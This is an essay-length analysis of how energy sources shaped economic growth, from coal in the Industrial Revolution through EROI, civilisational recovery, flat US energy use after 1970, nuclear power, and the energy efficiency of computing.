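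Coal's small share of cotton mills' costs is weak evidence that the mills could have done without it. As Fernihough and O'Rourke note, British cotton mills in 1875–84 burned ten pounds of coal for every pound of raw cotton, and coal was a small part of their costs because it was cheap and abundant. An input can be cheap and still be essential. Prices paid when coal was abundant are a good guide to the effect of losing a little of it, but they are unreliable for judging what would happen if all of it were gone.

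Households used about 35 percent of the coal in the 1860s, so at the same yield, replacing all the coal would have taken some 72 million acres of woodland, more than twice the area of England. Clark and Jacks show only that Baltic and Canadian forests could have supplied the households, and they call their conclusion about industry "no more than an interesting suggestion". Their case is much stronger for the start of the Industrial Revolution, because the textile industry was already well under way by the 1820s, before a shortage of fuel would have hurt it much. Charcoal from woods covering half of Britain could have supported the production of at most 1.25 million tonnes of iron a year, far more than the 180,000 tonnes Britain produced in 1800 but only half the 2.5 million it produced in 1850. Britain could probably have replaced coal in 1780, at some expense, but it is hard to see what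 it could have used instead by 1860.

### Cities near coalfields

Fernihough and O'Rourke tested coal's influence by comparing the growth of cities near coalfields with that of distant ones. If coal mattered, the nearer cities should have grown faster once people had machines that used it, but not before. Near and far cities may differ in other ways, so they compared changes in growth. People may also have found coal near cities because they looked there, so they used distance to rocks from the Carboniferous period, where coal tends to lie and whose location cities could not have affected.

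In an earlier version of their paper, Fernihough and O'Rourke found that coal-using technology accounts for about 60 percent of the growth of European city populations between 1750 and 1900. In the published version (2021), they found no relationship between a city's growth and its distance from coal before 1750, and a substantial one afterwards.

This is strong evidence that coal affected where growth happened, but weaker evidence about how much growth there was. If a mill owner builds in Manchester instead of Norwich to save on fuel, Manchester grows and Norwich doesn't, and the comparison counts the difference as an effect of coal even if Europe as a whole gained little. The comparison also measures city population, not income, and Fernihough and O'Rourke accept that some readers will not see their result as a direct test of coal's effect on growth.

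Cherniwchan and Moreno-Cruz (2026), in *Energy Transitions in the Long Run*, found a different kind of effect in an earlier period, using the population of English counties between 1086 and 1750. Henry VIII began to dissolve the monasteries in the 1530s, which changed who could profit from the coal under their land. This helps to separate the effect of coal on a county's population from the effect of a growing population on demand for coal. They estimate that the switch from wood to coal had raised population density in the affected counties by about 28 percent by 1750. Over two centuries, that comes to little more than a tenth of a percent a year. For a long time, the main effect of early coal was to let England feed and warm more people.

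### Precondition and trigger

The timing in the city study is odd if coal is the cause, because the rocks were as close to the cities in 1650 as in 1850. An exchange under Jason Crawford's *Why was progress so slow in the past* is about this point.

Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, asks why nobody built a threshing machine in the 1300s. He lists what was missing: inventors with spare time, precise metal parts, roads, newspapers, investors, and patents. A commenter answers that there wasn't enough surplus energy, and calls this the most important bottleneck at every stage of history. Crawford replies that technology made the surplus available, so the surplus can't explain technology. The commenter answers that people harvested fossil fuels rather than creating them, and that without this store, which is far older than the species, technological progress would have levelled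 off. Crawford accepts that the fuel lay outside human control but points out that it had always been there. He thinks technology is the immediate explanation for why people began to use it on a large scale only in the 1700s or so.

Both can be right, because they answer different questions. A precondition is something an event can't happen without, while a trigger is a change that determines when it happens. Dry grass is a precondition of a grass fire and a spark is the trigger, though in a wet country the first dry week may be the trigger instead. The coal in the ground didn't change between 1300 and 1800, so it can't have been a trigger. It may still have been a precondition, but finding out requires comparing places, or hypothetical worlds, with and without it, as Clark and Jacks, and also Mokyr, tried to do.

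The *use* of coal did change, and could have been a trigger. In the economic historian Robert Allen's account, cheap coal influenced the timing of the Industrial Revolution without a jump in supply. Coal was already cheap in England when trade made the country prosperous and raised wages. The combination of high wages and cheap fuel made it worth inventing machines that burned coal to save labour, which would have lost money almost anywhere else. As engineers made the machines more efficient, they became profitable in other countries too.

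Wrigley, the commenter and Allen do not provide enough support for the claim that a sudden jump in energy is necessary. Wrigley argues that growth could not have *continued* without a source of energy that was free of the limits of land. This means the energy supply had to be able to grow, but it did not have to jump suddenly, let alone before growth began, and in England there was no such jump.

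### One curve or several

Some people doubt that there was an acceleration to explain, at least for the economy as a whole. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander shows a graph of British GDP over the centuries, which has no visible abrupt change in slope, and asks where the Industrial Revolution is.

Alexander and Paul Christiano have both put forward a more ambitious version, in which a single rule produced nearly all of economic history. More people have more ideas, better ideas support more people, and the larger population has ideas faster still. The growth rate g then rises with the size of the economy y:

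g = s × yᴮ

where s and B are constants. This is the same feedback equation that modellers use for AI capability, with B equal to r − 1, so any B above zero sends the curve to infinity in a finite time. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the second 500 and the third 250, then infinitely many fit into 2,000 years. When B = 1 the curve is a hyperbola, and the time to the next doubling is always half the time left before the curve becomes infinite.

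On this reading the Industrial Revolution was no break in the growth of total output. Until then, extra output had mostly turned into extra people. Around 1650 to 1800 output began to grow faster than people could have children, so income per person rose instead. Coal was one good idea among many, and the equation contains no term for energy. (The pattern fails after about 1960, when growth stopped accelerating.)

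The evidence is a plot of the world economy's doubling time against the number of years before 2020, with both axes logarithmic. The points fall roughly on a straight line until 1960. One objection is that 2020 is an arbitrary choice. Counted back from 2020, the years 1960 and 2010 are 60 and 10 years away, a factor of six. Counted back from 2100, they are 140 and 90 years away, a factor of about 1.6, so the gap between them on the plot is only a quarter as wide. The most recent points then bunch together, and a straight line passes close to them as well. The choice of end date therefore partly determines when growth appears to become infinite and how sharp the break in 1960 looks.

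The choice of end date matters less for the Industrial Revolution, since changing it barely moves the points around 1800. A bigger weakness is that the years from 1700 to 1850 fill less than a tenth of the width of a plot that runs from 10,000 BCE to 2010 and counts back from 2020, so readers would miss a short break there. David Roodman, who built a statistical version of the hyperbolic model, describes a test for such a break in a comment on Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. When fitted to data up to 1700, his model gave only about a one-in-ten chance that output would be as high as it was in 1820. This result suggests a break but doesn't establish that one occurred.

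Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, offers the main alternative. Robin Hanson, an economist, treats history as three periods of steady exponential growth. In his preferred model the world economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it will double every 6.3 years once industry fully dominates. He combines an old mode x with a new one y by the formula

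(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

in which a large value of a makes a sharp switch and a value near zero a slow one. The model's average error is 1.7 percent, against 10 percent for the best hyperbola. But it has more numbers to adjust, and Christiano objects that a theory with more free parameters should start from a lower probability.

The data aren't yet good enough to show whether the Industrial Revolution was a real change of phase. Estimates of world output before about 1800 come mostly from population estimates, which Garfinkel calls guesses for much of the world. He leans towards a real change of phase but says he holds this view loosely.

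The answer to the energy question, though, depends little on which side is right. Even in Hanson's model, industry arrives so gradually that it overtakes the old mode only in about 2020. The value of a is 0.094 for industry, compared with 2.4 for farming. Christiano doubts that a sudden change in fossil-fuel use fits the timing of the acceleration, and he notes that many industries sped up without such fuels. Garfinkel, who disagrees with him on almost everything else, agrees that coal can't explain faster world growth between 1500 and 1800, because it did not matter much until the nineteenth century.

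Hanson also suggests that the driver of a new growth mode should be something that was already growing at the new, faster rate while it was still too small to affect the total. English coal grew much faster than the rest of the energy supply, but it took 38 years to double before 1700 and more than twenty after 1800. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took about a century to double. Hanson considers this weak evidence that networks of specialists who share knowledge drove the new mode.

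## From wood to coal to solar power: must each source lead to the next?

English miners dug their first coal with muscle, wooden props and iron made with charcoal. The sequence reading of the smooth-gradient claim generalises from cases like this, where one energy source helped people reach the next. In the strongest form of this reading, progress would stop if any one source were missing.

Modern energy sources have also depended on earlier ones. In Do the Math's *Shedding our Fossil Fuel Suit*, the physicist Tom Murphy points out that nobody has built a major hydroelectric dam without fossil fuels, which also supplied most of the energy used to build every nuclear plant, wind turbine and solar panel. Vaclav Smil, in Scientific American's *Why Shifting from Fossil Fuels to Cleaner Alternatives Will Require Fossil Fuels*, calls a wind turbine "a pure embodiment of power from fossil fuels",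 because steel and cement makers burn coal.

But this is a fact about how people built the first turbines and panels, and later ones may not need the older energy sources. The harder question is whether a new source can supply the energy to build its own replacement, with enough left over for everybody else.

### What it costs to get energy

Energy return on investment, or EROI, is the energy a source delivers over its life divided by the energy people use to obtain that energy. The share of the delivered energy left for other uses is 1 − 1/EROI.

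| EROI | Share left for other uses | Gross output needed for 100 units of net energy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 102 |
| 10 | 90% | 111 |
| 5 | 80% | 125 |
| 2 | 50% | 200 |
| 1.1 | 9% | 1,100 |

If a society's energy return on energy invested fell from 50 to 10, it could keep the same net energy by raising gross output 9 percent. A smaller fall, from 5 to 2, would require 60 percent more. Below about 5, net energy shrinks so quickly that energy analysts speak of a "net energy cliff".

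Researchers disagree about the return on solar power. In *Climbing the Energy Ladder* (2025), the economist Derek Lemoine cites two studies that put the return on a whole renewable energy system at about 5. He also cites researchers who think the return on renewables is already fairly high and will rise as the technology improves.

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Suppose a panel takes 1 unit of energy to make and delivers 15 over its life, an EROI of 15. Supplying power at night also requires batteries and spare capacity. If those take another 1.5 units to make and waste 2.5 units of the panel's output, the whole system delivers 12.5 units for the 2.5 used to make it, an EROI of 5. Both figures are correct, but the lower one is more useful for judging what it would take to run a whole country on panels.

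Even an energy return of 5 is above the range where net energy falls steeply. A society that went from 10 to 5 would need about an eighth more gross output to keep the same net supply. Some analysts think that a modern society needs a return of 10 or 11, which would make 5 too low. But the published minimums that Lemoine lists run from 1.1 to 15, which is too wide a range to settle whether 5 is enough.

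EROI also leaves out time. A source with an EROI of 10 might take one year or five to produce as much energy as was used to build it, and that time limits how fast the source can grow. Some researchers therefore expect a rapid switch to renewables to leave less energy for other uses during the switch.

Murphy accepts that renewables return far more energy than it takes to build and run them. His main worry is high heat, because wind, water and sunlight mostly give electricity, and an electric coil hot enough to melt steel would melt too. He allows that an electric arc can get hotter, but only in small volumes. He overstates the difficulty, since steelmakers already melt scrap in arc furnaces that hold a hundred tonnes or more. Making iron from ore and cement from limestone without fossil fuels is harder, and nobody yet does either on the scale that a world without them would need.

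### Four kinds of energy source

Lemoine makes the most careful argument that the order of sources matters. He adds energy to a standard model of economic growth, so that firms combine it with labour and machines. He then asks what happens to output per person under each kind of energy source if technology does not improve.

He calls wood and crops *harvested* resources. They need land, and the amount of land is fixed, so a growing population has less of it per head. Output per person falls unless technical progress is faster than

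energy's share of output × land's share of energy production × population growth

If both shares are one half and the population grows by 0.4 percent a year, productivity has to rise by 0.1 percent a year just to keep people from getting poorer.

Coal is a *mined* resource. People can open more mines, so a population that doubles can double its mines, miners and coal. Output per person then holds steady without any technical progress, provided that coal is abundant or discoveries keep pace with population. It can't grow this way alone, because labour per person stays fixed. But once coal has stopped limited land from holding back output, even slight technical progress makes people richer. Lemoine calls this "energy-enabled growth", and it partly reconciles the two sides of the argument about coal in the Industrial Revolution. Something else may have driven growth, while coal allowed it to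 continue.

Oil and gas are tapped resources. Drilling a well takes labour, machines and energy, but pressure then pushes the oil out, and extra workers can't make it flow faster. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is below 1, energy is essential to drilling. If each well also yields too little, keeping output per person level would take more energy for drilling than the whole economy produces, so output per person declines. If σ is above 1 and energy is very productive, the economy taps deposits faster than anyone finds new ones. In Lemoine's simulations these declines are slow, about 0.03 percent a year in the first case and 0.3 percent in the second.

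Solar panels are a *manufactured* resource. Like wells, they deliver energy for years after the initial effort, but factories make them, and they can't run out of deposits. With σ below 1 and a low enough yield, a solar economy declines just as an oil economy would. With σ above 1 and a high enough yield, it can do something that no earlier source allows, which is to grow without technical progress. Energy gradually replaces the other inputs to panel-making, and the supply E follows

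dE/dt = (a × s − λ) × E

where s is the share of energy that goes into making panels, λ is the fraction of panels that wear out each year, and a is the yearly output gained for each unit of energy invested.

Suppose each unit of energy invested in solar panels yields 0.4 units a year, a fifth of all energy goes into panels, and 4 percent of panels wear out each year. Energy supply then grows by 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.04, or 4 percent a year. The energy return on investment (EROI), measured in the usual way over the panels' lifetime, is 0.4/0.04, or 10. Lemoine defines EROI as one plus the growth in annual supply per unit of energy invested, which gives 1.2 for the same economy. His threshold for keeping output per person constant, one plus the rate of population growth, therefore can't be compared with the minimums of 5 or 10 in the engineering literature.

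The condition on substitution may be hard to meet. Lemoine cites an estimate of 0.42 for σ in mining, which he calls noisy. If panel factories resemble mines, energy can't fully replace the other inputs. He also finds a second route to growth, in which robots make both the panels and more robots. This works even if σ is 1, as long as panels and robots are productive enough.

Neither route amounts to a takeoff in Lemoine's model, because making everything else still takes human labour. If energy accounts for 5 percent of the value of output and labour for 60 percent, energy growth of 4 percent a year raises output per person by only about 0.3 percent a year. His own simulation gives 0.2 to 0.3 percent.

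### The energy ladder

Lemoine adds a one-time cost per person for developing each new source to explain why coal and oil may have been necessary stages. The cost covers finding the resource, learning to use it and refitting the economy. Coal costs the least to develop because people could see it at the surface. Solar costs the most because people have to understand how light produces electricity and then turn that knowledge into a product. Society must pay each cost out of what it produces with its existing source.

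Suppose a wood-burning society can spare at most 10 units of output per person to develop a new energy source, and that developing coal takes 5 units, oil 20 and solar 60. Coal makes the society richer, so it can spare 30 units and develop oil. Oil raises the limit to 100, which is enough to develop solar. Without coal, the society could never move beyond wood, and without oil it would stop at coal because 30 units is too few to develop solar.

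This states the sequence version of the smooth-gradient claim exactly, but Lemoine proves only that *some* set of costs would make the fossil stages necessary. He doesn't estimate whether the real costs were that high. His result also assumes that technology doesn't improve. With steady technical progress, he notes, every source could eventually become attainable. He reasonably leaves progress out because new ideas may themselves take energy, but this means the model can't show that a world without coal would have been stuck permanently. And if the cost is a fixed sum for the whole society, population growth reduces each person's share, so a missing energy source only delays the move to later ones.

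The least realistic assumption is that a society must use all the resources needed to develop a new energy source at once. Edmond Becquerel discovered the photovoltaic effect in 1839, and Bell Labs made the first practical silicon cell in 1954. Societies spread the scientific work over more than a century and didn't use a large amount of resources in any single year.

In a revision dated December 2025, Lemoine drops the ladder of energy sources and begins a quantitative study of climate change, which is still unfinished. He keeps a remark that reaching cleaner sources "may have required burning fossil resources", which is about the strongest claim the model can support.

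### Starting again without easy coal

The astronomer Fred Hoyle argued without qualification that once the coal, oil and high-grade metal ores are gone, no species could climb from primitive conditions to high technology. In the 1964 passage, reproduced in Today in Science History's *One-Shot Quotes*, he wrote that each planet gets "one chance, and one chance only" to make that climb.

The astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell took up the question in a 2015 essay, which imagines that a catastrophe kills most people and the survivors have to industrialise again. Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* quotes his answer: "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult."

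*Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (Isegoria, 2015) includes an extract that treats heat as a bigger concern than electricity for survivors rebuilding civilisation. Windmills and waterwheels could turn generators, and people could travel by electric train and tram. But making iron, brick, cement and glass takes great heat, and mirrors that concentrate sunlight have trouble matching a blast furnace. The survivors would have to burn something, most obviously wood.

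Wood competes with food for land, as it did in Wrigley's account of England, but Dartnell is more optimistic about yields than the economic historians. According to the passage in Subrealism's *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), a hectare of coppice, woodland cut back every few years to regrow from its stumps, provides as much energy a year as 5 to 10 tonnes of coal. Clark and Jacks's figure for English woodland works out at about 2 tonnes. At Dartnell's yields, replacing all the coal of the 1860s would have taken roughly 15 to 31 million acres instead of 72 million, which is still between half and nearly all of England. He suggests that a society without coal would do better in parts of Scandinavia or Canada, which have fast streams for hydropower as well as large forests.

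Blast furnaces in Brazil make pig iron with charcoal from fast-growing eucalyptus, an example of industrial heat without coal that Dartnell gives in *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?* (Lall, 2015). A small population could probably spare the land this takes, but billions of people could not. Leftover solar panels would help only for a time. They lose about 1 percent of their output a year, so even if nothing else failed, they would be down to half after 69 years, and making new ones takes much the same skills as making computer chips.

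Luisa Rodriguez, who researched recovery from collapse under Dartnell's supervision, is more hopeful. She rejects Hoyle's premise because plenty of coal remains near the surface. In 2018 one American surface mine, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons, twice as much as Great Britain did in 1850. Metal is even less of a problem, because the ruins would be full of steel that has already been smelted. In the 1980s a machinist built a complete metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap.

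Survivors would also have examples to copy and books to explain them. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries in the world, including about 80,000 in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. This may be the best reply to Hoyle, because survivors, unlike the first people to industrialise, would already know that a steam engine is possible and would only have to find out how to build one.

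Still, people can have written knowledge without the skill to use it. By Rodriguez's own account, Europeans mostly lost the ability to build in concrete until 1824, even though the Pantheon was still standing. Long Now describes how the designer Thomas Thwaites smelted ore and made plastic from oil to build a toaster from scratch, but the toaster worked for only thirty seconds.

Rodriguez's estimates are rough. She guesses that the remaining resources and equipment would together make recovery run at between half and one and a half times the original pace, before counting the help from surviving knowledge. On favourable assumptions, she estimates that the whole recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years. She wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020, and later warned that parts of it are probably wrong and that she now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely, mainly because of extreme climate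 change. She also thinks resources could run short after many collapses, so Hoyle may be right about a much later attempt, though he was probably wrong about the second.

### Old sources stay in use

The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz shows in *More and More and More* that people have kept using old energy sources as they adopted new ones. They burn about two billion cubic metres of wood a year, three times as much as a century ago. In 2019 wood supplied twice as much energy as nuclear fission, and twice as much as wind and solar power combined. Coal had its strongest growth between 1980 and 2010, and miners dug 95 percent of all the coal in history after 1900.

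The familiar picture of one fuel replacing another comes partly from a choice of graph. In *The Accumulation of Energies*, a review of the book, Bickhardt recounts that the physicist Cesare Marchetti and his colleagues began in the 1970s to plot each fuel's *share* of total energy instead of its amount. If wood provides all 10 units of energy a society uses, and later 20 units out of 200, its share has fallen from 100 percent to 10 percent while its use has doubled. Wrigley's figures for coal's rising share are sound, but wood's falling share doesn't mean the world stopped needing it.

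Fressoz's explanation is that energy sources depend on one another. Coal mines needed timber to hold up their roofs, and railways needed wooden sleepers. Cars burned oil, but they were built from steel, which took coal to make. He calls these relationships symbioses.

In practice a society draws on several energy sources at once, which is a problem for Lemoine's ladder, in which an economy uses one at a time. A society can often make up for a missing source by using more of the others. But Fressoz makes the dependence of one source on another look stronger, because coal mines needed new wooden props every year they operated, long after people had learned to mine.

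Past accumulation doesn't prove that replacement is impossible, as Fressoz says. Recent figures are mixed. Use of every major fuel grew in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). Over the past decade, wind and solar power expanded fivefold, while coal grew by 6 percent, oil by 9 and gas by 21, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* (2026). In electricity, however, replacement may have begun. Renewables and nuclear power met all the growth in world demand for electricity in 2025, and output from fossil fuels was flat. In China, renewables reduced the amount of coal that power stations burned, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*.

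Total energy demand grew by 1.3 percent that year, slightly less than the average for the previous decade. So the world's energy supply did not jump, even though solar power was the largest contributor to growth.

### Connected, but not necessarily smooth

A sequence of energy sources is *connected* if people can reach each new source with the energy, tools and knowledge they already have. It is *smooth* if each step is also small. The evidence that energy sources have been connected is overwhelming, and it could hardly be otherwise, because people can only build a power station with energy they already have. Smoothness is a much stronger condition, and neither Lemoine's model nor the history requires it.

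In the ladder example, the society with oil could spare 100 units of output. It could use 60 to develop solar, or go straight to a quite different source that takes 90. A society's spare output limits how large a step it can take, and that output grows as the society gets richer. The output needed to reach a source doesn't determine how much energy the source will provide, so a small step could bring an enormous supply.

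Rich economies have developed new energy sources without the intermediate steps that poor ones would have needed. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and within twenty years reactors were feeding electricity into public grids, although nobody had used uranium as a minor fuel first. Governments have since funded decades of research on fusion, which has yet to supply power to a grid. England in 1700 had neither the physics nor the spare output for such a project, so it needed a fuel that people could find at the surface and burn in a grate.

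Wealth can't make a source yield net energy if its EROI stays below 1, and a rich economy that lost its specialised suppliers might have to cross the same gap between energy sources again. But a modern society may be able to cross, through an expensive research programme, a gap that would have trapped a society dependent on wood.

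## Flat energy use after 1970, nuclear power and the growth of computing

Nuclear fission was the largest single improvement in fuel ever made. Complete fission of a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about three million times as much energy as burning a kilogram of coal. The first commercial reactors opened in the 1950s. Within about twenty-five years, energy use per person in the United States had stopped growing, while computers kept improving faster than almost any earlier technology. This period is therefore a test of how an extraordinary new energy source affects supply and growth, and of how far a technology like computing can advance without one.

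### A dense fuel and a modest supply

Fission did bring a jump in the effectiveness of explosives. According to Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT by 1940. By 1945 the best one was 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 it was five million times as effective. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump equaled 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and more than 3,000 years even with a straight-line trend or with early gunpowder left out.

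The first atomic bombs didn't make explosive energy suddenly cheaper. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. In 1946, the same energy from an atomic bomb cost about $16,800 counting only the cost of building one more bomb, or $111,000 if the whole cost of the Manhattan Project is spread across the nine bombs built by then.

*The abruptness of nuclear weapons* attributes the jump from chemical to nuclear explosives to physics. There are only a few kinds of stored energy in nature, with a huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy, so no series of slightly better explosives could have led from one to the other. Energy per kilogram also matters a great deal in war, because an aircraft has to carry the bomb. A power station does not have to be carried, and the same essay finds no major discontinuity in nuclear power.

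Figures from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) support this. In 2025 American reactors supplied 8.2 of the 96.3 quadrillion British thermal units (Btu, 1,055 joules each) of energy the country used, or 8.5 percent. In the late 1960s American energy use was growing by about 2.7 quadrillion Btu a year. If all the reactors of 2025 had started up on a single day in 1970, they would have added about three years of growth at that rate, well short of the ten-year threshold for a discontinuity.

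Fission shows that a millionfold gain in a fuel's energy density can have a small effect on how much power people get. Total energy supply didn't jump, so we can't learn from fission what such a jump would do.

### Why reactors stayed expensive

A denser fuel reduces only the cost of fuel. A nuclear plant needs turbines, generators, cooling and power lines, as a coal plant does, plus a reactor and a containment building. Most of the price of its electricity pays for construction, so the electricity would be only a little cheaper if uranium were free.

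Construction became slower and more expensive. In the United States, reactors begun in the mid-1960s often took five or six years to build. Many that opened in the 1980s had taken more than ten, and cost several times as much per kilowatt after adjusting for inflation. Delay adds to the cost because the owner pays interest on a plant that is not yet earning anything. Suppose a company spends $1 billion at an even rate and borrows at 10 percent a year. Interest adds about $280 million if the work takes five years, and about $870 million if it takes twelve.

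Regulation caused some of the delay. American regulators changed safety rules while plants were under construction, which forced builders to redo finished work, and they changed more rules after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. But utilities had begun to cancel orders several years before the accident. Demand for electricity grew much more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973, and interest rates were high. Utilities eventually cancelled more than a hundred reactors. The industry still builds more slowly than it once did. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost some $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate.

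France is a better test of what fission could have done. The government backed a few standard designs, and reactors went from less than a tenth of the country's electricity in the early 1970s to about three-quarters by 1990, which makes it hard to argue that reactors are inherently slow to build. But they largely replaced oil and coal in power stations, and no takeoff followed. The French economy grew less than half as fast in the 1980s as it had in the 1960s.

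### Energy use per person since 1970

The figures below come from the EIA's September 2026 data, with energy converted to average power. The last column is energy use per person divided by energy use per dollar.

| Year | Energy use per person, kilowatts | Energy per dollar of US output, Btu | Output per person, 2017 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 7.4 | 13,640 | 16,100 |
| 1970 | 10.8 | 12,420 | 25,900 |
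| 2000 | 11.5 | 6,860 | 50,000 |
| 2025 | 9.4 | 4,040 | 69,800 |

In 2025 the average American used 12 percent less energy than in 1970, while economic output per person was 2.7 times as high. Energy use per person has also levelled off or fallen in other rich countries, though at different times. In Britain it is more than a third lower than in 1970. In Japan it rose until the early 2000s and has since fallen by about a fifth.

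Part of the American decline comes from real gains in efficiency. EIA's *Use of energy explained* lists better appliances, insulation, vehicles and gas-fired power stations among the causes, along with the movement of people to warmer states and lower production of metals and other energy-intensive goods. By 2019 industry used 36 percent less energy per person than in 1973, according to the US Department of Energy (2020), while transport used about as much as in 1974. Americans still buy steel and aluminium, but the energy used to make imported metal appears in other countries' statistics. The table therefore overstates the fall in the energy needed to support an American way of life.

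### Did flat energy use slow progress down?

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, thinks the levelling-off was a disaster. In his book *Where Is My Flying Car?*, he asks why so many things people expected in the 1960s never arrived. In *Running on Empty* (2021), which presents and extends a passage from the book, he describes a 300-year trend of about 7 percent annual growth in usable energy. He calls it the Henry Adams curve, after the historian who measured progress by coal, and divides it into 3 percent from population growth, 2 percent from greater efficiency and 2 percent from greater energy use per person. Energy use per person stopped growing in the 1970s, and Hall blames this for slower progress in everything that takes a lot of energy, including transport and construction. Forecasts about computers and communication did much better because those technologies needed little energy.

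Energy does limit some technologies. Airliners are no faster than they were around 1960, and better software can't remove the extra energy that faster flight requires. At a given altitude, air resistance grows with the square of speed, so flying twice as fast takes about four times the energy per kilometre and eight times the power.

But the trend is weaker than Hall's graph suggests. *The Gee-Whiz Energy Graph* (Schroeder, 2022) shows that the graph's vertical axis starts at 2 kilowatts instead of zero, and that its smooth curve is a 2 percent exponential shifted up by 2.5 kilowatts. When all energy sources are counted, American energy use per person stayed near 4 kilowatts through the nineteenth century, then grew by an average of 1.4 percent a year from 1897 to 1973, roughly tripling. By this measure, the United States built its railways, telegraphs and much of its early industry while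 energy use per person was flat.

Hall answers that firewood shouldn't count because most of it did no useful work. He points out that Thomas Jefferson had to break the ice on his washbasin in winter despite all the wood Americans burned. This is a fair point about the nineteenth century, but if we count only useful energy before 1900, we have to do the same after 1970. Modern furnaces, refrigerators and cars deliver more useful energy from the same fuel, so the flat line after 1970 would slope upwards.

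Population growth explains more of the slowdown than Hall allows. The American population last grew by 3 percent a year around 1860. The EIA's figures imply that it grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 1950 to 1970 and has grown by 0.9 percent a year since. Over the same two periods, growth in total output fell from 3.9 to 2.7 percent a year. Slower population growth accounts for about half of that fall, and slower growth in output per person, from 2.4 to 1.8 percent a year, accounts for the rest. If output per person had kept growing at 2.4 percent, Americans would have been about 37 percent richer in 2025. That would have been a large gain, but not a takeoff. Flat energy use would account for all of that lost income only if nothing else had slowed the growth of output per person.

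Other causes include schooling, which had risen quickly in the middle of the century and couldn't keep rising at that rate, and permission to build, which became harder to get in many countries. In the hyperbolic model of history, growth stopped accelerating around 1960 because population growth did, more than a decade before energy use levelled off.

Prices offer another way to test Hall's argument. If a shortage of energy had been holding Americans back, they should have used more once it became cheap. Spending on energy rose from 7.7 percent of US output in 1970 to 13.1 percent in 1980, so a shortage fits the 1970s well. But by 1998 the share had fallen to 5.8 percent, and in 2000 household electricity cost 16 percent less than in 1970 after inflation. Yet energy use per person rose by 4 percent in the 1990s, so apparently most people had as much energy as they wanted at that price.

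Hall could reply that the price should have been much lower. The real price of household electricity fell by 35 percent in the 1960s. Had it kept falling at that rate, it would have reached about a tenth of its actual level by 2025, and nobody knows what people would have built with electricity that cheap. This is his strongest argument, though the rising cost of reactors gives little reason to think that fission would have lowered the price that far.

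Some writers who share Hall's disappointment don't treat energy as the main cause. *The Anti-Promethean Backlash* (2022) describes a cultural turn in which rich democracies gave up on trips to the Moon, supersonic passenger flight and nuclear power after achieving all three, and it presents flat energy use as a result of that turn. Hall's favourite example, the flying car, also fits this explanation better. In Next Big Idea Club's *Where Is My Flying Car?*, he says that no technological or economic reason prevents people from having flying cars now. If he is right, today's energy supply isn't the obstacle. Pueyo, in *What Future Energy Revolutions Do We Need?*, treats the slump in energy use as only one cause of slow productivity growth, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

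### Koomey's law

While energy use stayed flat after 1970, computers kept becoming more energy-efficient. Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, collected the speed and power draw of computers at full load from 1946 to 2009. The number of computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years, a pattern now called Koomey's law. That makes forty doublings in 63 years, or about a trillionfold improvement.

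The energy efficiency of computing was already doubling every 1.35 years in the age of vacuum tubes, before the microchip. Heat made those machines unreliable, so designers had good reason to reduce it. Later, chipmakers shrank transistors mainly to make them cheaper and faster. Smaller transistors also use less energy because they move fewer electrons each time they switch, and without that saving the chips would have overheated.

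Until the early 2000s, engineers could lower the voltage as transistors shrank, so a chip of a given size drew about the same power however many transistors it held. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down because transistors leak current at very low voltages even when they are off. Koomey re-examined his data in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* and found that the doubling time for energy efficiency had lengthened to 2.6 years after 2000. *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and Escobar, 2024) estimates 2.29 years for the most efficient high-performance computers between 2008 and 2023. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Epoch AI, 2024) gives about two years for AI chips.

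Even the slower pace is much faster than in other industries. The energy research group EPRINC calculates that the American economy improved its energy efficiency by 1.6 percent a year between 1949 and 2025.

A comparison between ENIAC and a recent chip shows how much the improvements add up to. ENIAC performed about 5,000 additions a second. With Chaisson's figure of 50 kilowatts for its power draw, that is 0.1 additions per joule. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs up to 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule:

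1.4 × 10¹² / 0.1 = 1.4 × 10¹³

From ENIAC to the H100, the computation done per unit of energy rose 14-trillion-fold in 76 years, doubling every 1.7 years. Other sources put ENIAC's power at about 150 kilowatts, which would triple the gain. But ENIAC added ten-digit numbers, while the H100 figure is for much less precise arithmetic, so the comparison is accurate only to about an order of magnitude. One H100 draws about 700 watts. Enough ENIACs to match its speed would draw about 10¹⁶ watts, more than 500 times all the power humanity uses.

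Measured on a logarithmic scale, nearly all the growth in a single machine's performance came from efficiency. The number of machines also grew, from 2.1 million personal computers worldwide in 1980 to 1.2 billion in 2008, by Koomey and colleagues' count. Together they used far more electricity in 2008 than in 1980, but the grid's ordinary growth covered the increase.

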